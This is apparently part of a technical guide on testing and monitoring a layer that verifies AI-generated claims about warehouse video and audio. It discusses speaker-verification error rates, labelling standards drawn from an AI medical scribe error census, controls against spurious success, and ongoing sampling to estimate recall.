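Checking a speaker's identity is harder on phone calls. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026) tested five types of speaker model on passages of up to about a second. The lowest equal error rate was 28.7% on prepared recordings and 30.6% on live calls. ECAPA-TDNN had an error rate of 29.8% on the prepared recordings but did no better than chance on the live calls. Cutting each passage to 0.7 seconds raised the error rate of the best model on live calls by about one percentage point. Removing background noise before the comparison usually made the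 results worse, so the voice check should receive the original sound even if the recogniser gets a cleaned version.

The assistant can gain time by repeating the order aloud while the checks run. If the small verifier's result is still uncertain, the panel won't finish within two seconds, so the assistant should say that it is still checking and keep the belt stopped. These error rates are another reason to require a badge or a button press for a restart.

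### An overnight batch

At night, the plant can run the full panel on every clip from the day to find mistakes, though too late to prevent them. OpenAI's *Batch API* halves the price of model calls for customers who can wait up to 24 hours. The camera's full checks, which cost $1,037 a day at the regular price, would then cost more than $518, because the discount doesn't cover the other companies' models on the panel.

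The checks may also take longer than overnight because they need three batches in a row. The panel needs the list of claims, and the final judge needs the panel's votes. Each batch may take 24 hours, although OpenAI notes that batches often finish sooner. OpenAI cancels requests that run out of time, and the layer has to record those claims as "not checked".

Aligning a long recording with its transcript no longer requires a large server. In *Scaling Forced Alignment to End-User Devices*, Sorenson, Crandall and colleagues (2026) reduced the memory needed for a three-hour recording from 140 GB to 5 MB. On an ordinary processor, their method took a third as long as a standard program and gave the same result.

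Checking voices in bulk also takes little time and energy. *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model* (2026) measured the time and energy needed to compute embeddings for a test set of 9.7 million voice pairs. A small network took 46 minutes and 2.7 kWh, while a larger one took 2 hours 13 minutes and 8.5 kWh. Their equal error rates were 3.9% and 3.5%, respectively. A plant can easily run the larger one overnight.

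### Reusing results

The layer can reuse results across claims. One search for people and one for forklifts provide the boxes for claims 1, 3 and 4 in the warehouse report. The layer can also compute Ana's voice embedding in advance, so it can use a slower, more accurate model for it. When Torgashov and Köpüklü used such a model for the registered sample and their fast model for the new speech, the equal error rate fell from 1.51% to 0.86%. This works because they trained the fast model to match the slower one's embeddings.

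Verdicts are riskier to reuse because the scene can change within a second. The layer should reuse a verdict only for the same claim about the same frames or stretch of sound, and only until the verifier changes.

### Which claims to skip

Checking only the claims that affect an action can save the most time and money. In a test with AI coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that the agents solved 76.6% of tasks when 4% of their steps were checked, all near the end of the work. They solved slightly fewer, 75.0%, when every fifth step was checked, which covered 21% of the steps.

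For the warehouse, the layer could skip the colour of the vest, since neither rule uses it. But a later rule might cover visitors in orange vests, or an accident investigator might rely on the colour in a stored report. The layer should therefore take its list of important claims from the control program's current rules and mark every skipped claim as "not checked".

A more serious problem is that a false claim can be dangerous because it triggers no action. Suppose the report says that the worker stands beside a stack of pallets. No rule mentions pallets, so the layer saves money by skipping the claim. If the "pallets" are really a forklift, the speed limit should apply, but the unchecked error prevents it.

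To catch such errors, the layer can search every clip for people and forklifts, whether or not the report mentions them. The two searches take 30 milliseconds each, which adds about 0.06 seconds per frame. The plant can also send a random 1% of its reports, with every claim included, to the overnight panel. For the camera in the example, that is about 86 reports a day, which cost roughly $10 to check.

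## Testing whether the layer works

If a verification layer raises few flags, the generator may be making few errors, or the verifier may be missing many. To find out which, a builder needs to test the verifier on claims that people have checked against the raw input. The claims should come from the same generator, cameras and microphones that the layer will work with, because the share of errors a verifier catches depends on what produced them.

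A test could follow these steps:

1. Save clips and reports from ordinary operation on different days and shifts, and choose reports from them at random. The share of false claims will then be close to that in daily use.
2. Have at least two people judge each claim from the clip, without showing them the verifier's verdict. They should also note anything important that the report leaves out.
3. Divide the clips into two sets. Use the first to choose the thresholds and keep the second for the final test.
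4. Run the whole layer on the second set and count what it passes to the control program.

As in calibration, the third step keeps the test data separate from the data used to choose thresholds. Hsu and colleagues chose thresholds on 13.3% of their object mentions and tested them on a separate third. Yang and colleagues divided their samples so that no source image, video or recording appeared in more than one part.

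Here are invented results for the warehouse:

| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| In the reports | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the splitter | 8 | 0 |
| Passed by the verifier | 23 | 910 |
| Flagged by the verifier | 69 | 90 |

The verifier caught 69 of the 92 false claims it received, a recall of 75%, but the reports contained 100 false claims, so the layer as a whole caught only 69%. The verifier also wrongly flagged 90 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 9%. If reviewers restore 50 of these and the layer deletes the other 40, 4% of the true claims are lost. If the layer also rewrites four of the false claims it caught into new errors, 35 errors reach the control program: 8 from the splitter, 23 from the verifier and 4 from the rewriting. A test of the verifier alone would have found only the 23.

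### Agreeing on what counts as an error

The labels depend on the rules that labellers follow. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) introduces a collection of labelled errors about images. Under its instructions, labellers count a statement as a hallucination if it is more specific than the picture allows. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

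The warehouse needs rules like these for its own claims. One labeller may accept "beside the forklift" at three metres, while another accepts it only at one. If they settle the distance after seeing the verifier's results, their choice can make the verifier look better or worse.

An August 2026 census of AI medical scribes measured how much such rules can change a result. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial products on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The products produced 565 notes, which the researchers checked in two stages:

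1. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times. Eleven readings each looked for one known type of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 suspected errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to review.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

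The reviewers confirmed 618 suspected errors, many of them duplicates from different readings. At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The largest group concerned allergies and medication, followed by invented names and sexes. One note gave a patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Two products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. One doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed this to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied.

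None of the products had a patient record. Having one might have prevented the invented identities and some invented dates. Excluding those two groups of errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the suspected errors again, from 115 notes, with a more lenient instruction. They told it to confirm anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

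| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same products therefore failed on 28% or 97% of the notes, depending on the standard. Changing the model had a much smaller effect than changing the instruction. The instruction made an especially large difference for text under the wrong heading, where the share confirmed rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. A strict reviewer can nearly always defend such text because the information is correct, but a doctor would still want it moved.

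Neither standard gives the true error rate. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the flagged errors. They agreed with 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of the confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones to be real. The strict reviewers may have rejected too much, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever somebody had flagged. Including statements known to be correct would have helped to show which.

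Different standards also make audits hard to compare. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier studies. When Fox and colleagues instead measured the share of notes with at least one omission, they got 15.4%, close to the 18% in the California pilot. Pass rates in other audits, including Ontario's, also depend on what the assessors chose to count.

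Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but they published their instructions and verdicts so that others can repeat the census. A practical approach for the warehouse is to write the rules before the test, label a shared sample under a strict and a lenient version of them, and report both results. Comparisons over time should use the same version.

### What the census could not detect

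The reviewers in the census read transcripts and never heard the recordings. One product also received the transcript instead of the audio. If the transcript had "fifty" where the doctor said "fifteen", that product's note would match the transcript, and the reviewers would miss the error. For that product, the census tested only how well it turned a transcript into a note.

The other two products took the consultation audio as input, so comparing their notes with a correct transcript could reveal words they had misrecognized. But if the transcript was wrong and the product was right, the reviewers could count a correct note as an error. The reviewers also couldn't check whether a product had recognized a name correctly if the transcript marked it as inaudible.

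Some errors never reached the reviewers. They may have been missed in all twelve readings, or they may have been among the 7,780 that the model rated unimportant, which nobody checked. The rules excluded other errors. Of 40 rejected omissions sampled, the reviewers had rejected 10 because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a doctor would not look for it there.

To find these kinds of errors, people have to listen to some recordings in full and compare them with the notes, including notes that no model has flagged. The same applies to the warehouse. Labellers who work from a transcript of the clip will repeat its mistakes, and the layer will be marked correct for making the same ones.

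### Controls that expose a false success

A layer can reduce errors just by deleting a lot of text. SSAV, the method that searches for each object four times, removed 30% of the object claims in its caption test. If it had removed claims at random, a caption with one false object would still have had a 30% chance of losing that object.

Ren and colleagues tested this by deleting the same number of claims at random:

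| | Captions with a false object | False objects among all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Random deletion | 43.4% | 12.5% |
| SSAV | 32.8% | 8.2% |

Random deletion achieved more than a third of SSAV's improvement in the first column, and the rest came from choosing the right claims to delete. The second column is harder to improve with random deletion, which removes true claims as well as false ones. A builder should run this control on any layer that deletes text and count how many true claims each version keeps.

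A second control tests whether each score is specific to the claim it is assigned to. For three sets of difficult yes-or-no questions, Ren and colleagues shuffled SSAV's spatial scores between questions in the same set. The AUC fell from 63.3% to 60.0% with a quarter of the scores shuffled, 56.7% with half, 52.9% with three-quarters and 50.4% with all of them.

The control does not establish their conclusion that the spatial score depends on matching the claim to the right part of the image. Completely shuffled scores have no connection with the correct answers, so any verifier would end up near 50%, even one that ignored the image and scored only the object's name. Without shuffling, such a verifier could do fairly well in a warehouse by approving "forklift" and rejecting "bicycle".

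A stronger version of the control keeps the claim but gives the verifier a different image, then compares the new scores with the original labels. If the AUC hardly changes, the verifier isn't using the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) runs a similar test with blank images. Most of the detectors it tests do much worse without the picture, but two, PAS and SVAR, still score highly on three older models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their scores fall with some newer models, so a builder has to repeat the control whenever the generator changes.

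The same test can reveal a verifier that approves claims without evidence. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives models unrelated, blank or noisy images and counts how often they answer without expressing doubt or saying that the image is missing. For the warehouse, a builder could pair reports with clips from another day and replace some soundtracks with silence. The verifier should then approve almost no claims specific to the original clip.

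PAS and SVAR may have kept their scores partly because invented objects tend to appear late in a caption. Hsu and colleagues found that position alone separated invented objects from real ones with an AUC of 81% for LLaVA-1.5 and 67% to 72% for four newer models. A detector can therefore look useful merely because its score changes towards the end of the text.

To remove this advantage, the researchers selected real and invented objects with the same spread of positions. PAS then fell to between 51% and 53% on all five models, and SVAR to 51% on LLaVA-1.5. A probe of the models' internal states kept an AUC of 76% to 89%, so its results depended on more than position. Zohrabi and colleagues also separate the first mention of an object from later ones, since repetition can distort a detector's results in the same way.

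In the warehouse reports, the speaker's name usually comes in the second sentence. If the generator often gets names wrong, a verifier could score well by flagging second sentences. Comparing how often it flags true and false claims of the same type would reveal this.

### Why benchmarks flatter verifiers

A benchmark is a public collection of labelled examples. It saves a builder the work of labelling, but it usually represents an easier or different task. Hsu and colleagues' data and SSAV's caption test both use the 80 object types in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. These include people and trucks but not forklifts, pallets or safety vests. Errors about anything else don't count, so a verifier can score well without being tested on the objects that matter in a warehouse.

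The labels can also be wrong. The COCO annotators missed some objects, and the standard scoring method counts objects as hallucinations even when a caption mentions them without claiming they are present. Such mentions make up 28% to 37% of the supposed hallucinations of the four newer models.

Testing a verifier on outputs from old generators is another problem, because their errors are more common and often easier to find. OmniHallu-Bench, the test set that Yang and colleagues built for their system, uses descriptions from models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a hallucination rate of 39.2%. At that rate, a verifier's flags are correct far more often than in the earlier example, where one claim in ten was false.

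Removing disputed cases makes a test easier too. Three people labelled each sample in OmniHallu-Bench, and Yang and colleagues dropped those on which the three disagreed, about 24.3% of the initial samples. Their system correctly judged 82.6% of the claims in image descriptions. If disputed cases made up 24.3% of a test and the system got only half of them right, its accuracy would drop to about 75%.

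Some disputed samples have no correct answer, so removing them from the main score can be reasonable. A builder should still report how many there were and what the verifier did with them. In the warehouse, they might be clips in which a worker is half hidden behind a shelf, which the layer will have to handle every day. "Cannot tell" is often the right verdict on such clips, but a benchmark of only clear cases doesn't test whether the verifier gives it.

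A verifier can also earn credit for marking nothing. SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, asked teams to mark the false passages in answers about images. One of its scores measures how much a system's marks overlap with those of human labellers, and a system gets the full score for leaving an error-free answer unmarked. Abebe and Moslem report a score of 0.91 on error-free answers but 0.39 overall. In the competition's test sets, 15.5% to 25.5% of answers had no marked errors. If the share was similar in their data, their score on answers with errors was about 0.21 to 0.29.

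Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, found that systems marked nothing in 30.7% to 46.0% of cases, far more often than the labellers did. They recommend scoring this behaviour separately. The systems' ranking was also uncertain. When they repeatedly resampled the English test data, the leading system placed anywhere from first to tenth, so a small lead is a poor reason to choose one verifier over another.

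The competition also included a test meant to stay useful as the generating models change. Alongside answers from five models, it had 400 answers per language in which people had deliberately written errors. Systems ranked similarly on these and on model answers that a language model had selected to balance the types of error, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. The agreement with rankings on randomly chosen model answers was weaker, at 0.58 to 0.91.

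A plant can use both kinds of test. Changing "ten" to "two" in a correct report creates a claim known to be false, and a few hundred such changes can cover errors that rarely occur naturally. But the plant should choose its verifier based on the random sample of real reports, because the inserted errors may be easier to catch than those the generator makes.

### Watching the layer in use

The layer can first run alongside the existing system without controlling anything. Once it is live, the plant needs to keep checking a sample of the claims it passes.

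Suppose the layer handles 10,000 claims in a month. It flags 700, and reviewers find that 350 of them are false. They also check a random 300 of the 9,300 claims that passed and find 6 false ones, or 2%. That suggests 186 missed errors in total, so the estimated recall is:

350 / (350 + 186) = 65%

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of false claims among those passed could be from about 0.9% to 4.3%, which puts recall between 47% and 80%. Errors also tend to cluster in the same clips, which makes the result less certain. When Fox and colleagues allowed for several suspected errors coming from the same consultation in the scribe census, the uncertainty range for the share confirmed became twice as wide.

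The plant can reduce the uncertainty by combining several months of results, provided the generator and verifier haven't changed. It should also sample a larger share of the claims where an error would do the most harm, such as restart orders, and give those claims less weight when it estimates the overall rate.

After every update to either model, the plant should rerun a fixed set of clips through the layer. If the generator has changed, people have to label its new claims, because the old labels apply to the old text. A rise in the number of flags could come from more errors by the generator or more false alarms by the verifier. Running the old and new verifiers on the same reports shows which flags the verifier's update has added. Reviewers can then count the false alarms among them and divide that count by the number of true claims.

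Vendors may change a model without announcing it. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three scribes, so they could only record the dates they collected the notes. Rerunning the fixed clips every week would help a plant notice such changes. The plant should first run them several times on the same day, because a model's verdicts can vary without an update.

An average can hide a group for which the layer works badly. In this invented example, the overall recall is 85%:

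| | False claims | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Night shift | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The plant should report separate results for each language, accent, level of image quality and rare type of claim. It shouldn't assume which group will do worst. English had the lowest scores in SHROOM-Visions and Chinese the highest, although many models handle English better in other tests. The accent tests should use the voices of people who work at the site, including new staff. The image quality tests should include clips filmed through a dirty lens, clips filmed in poor light and clips with people partly out of view.

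Small groups need extra samples. With only ten false claims on the night shift, the true recall for that shift could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The plant could label more night clips or insert errors into correct reports from that shift. Until it has a better estimate, it can send night-time restart orders to a person.
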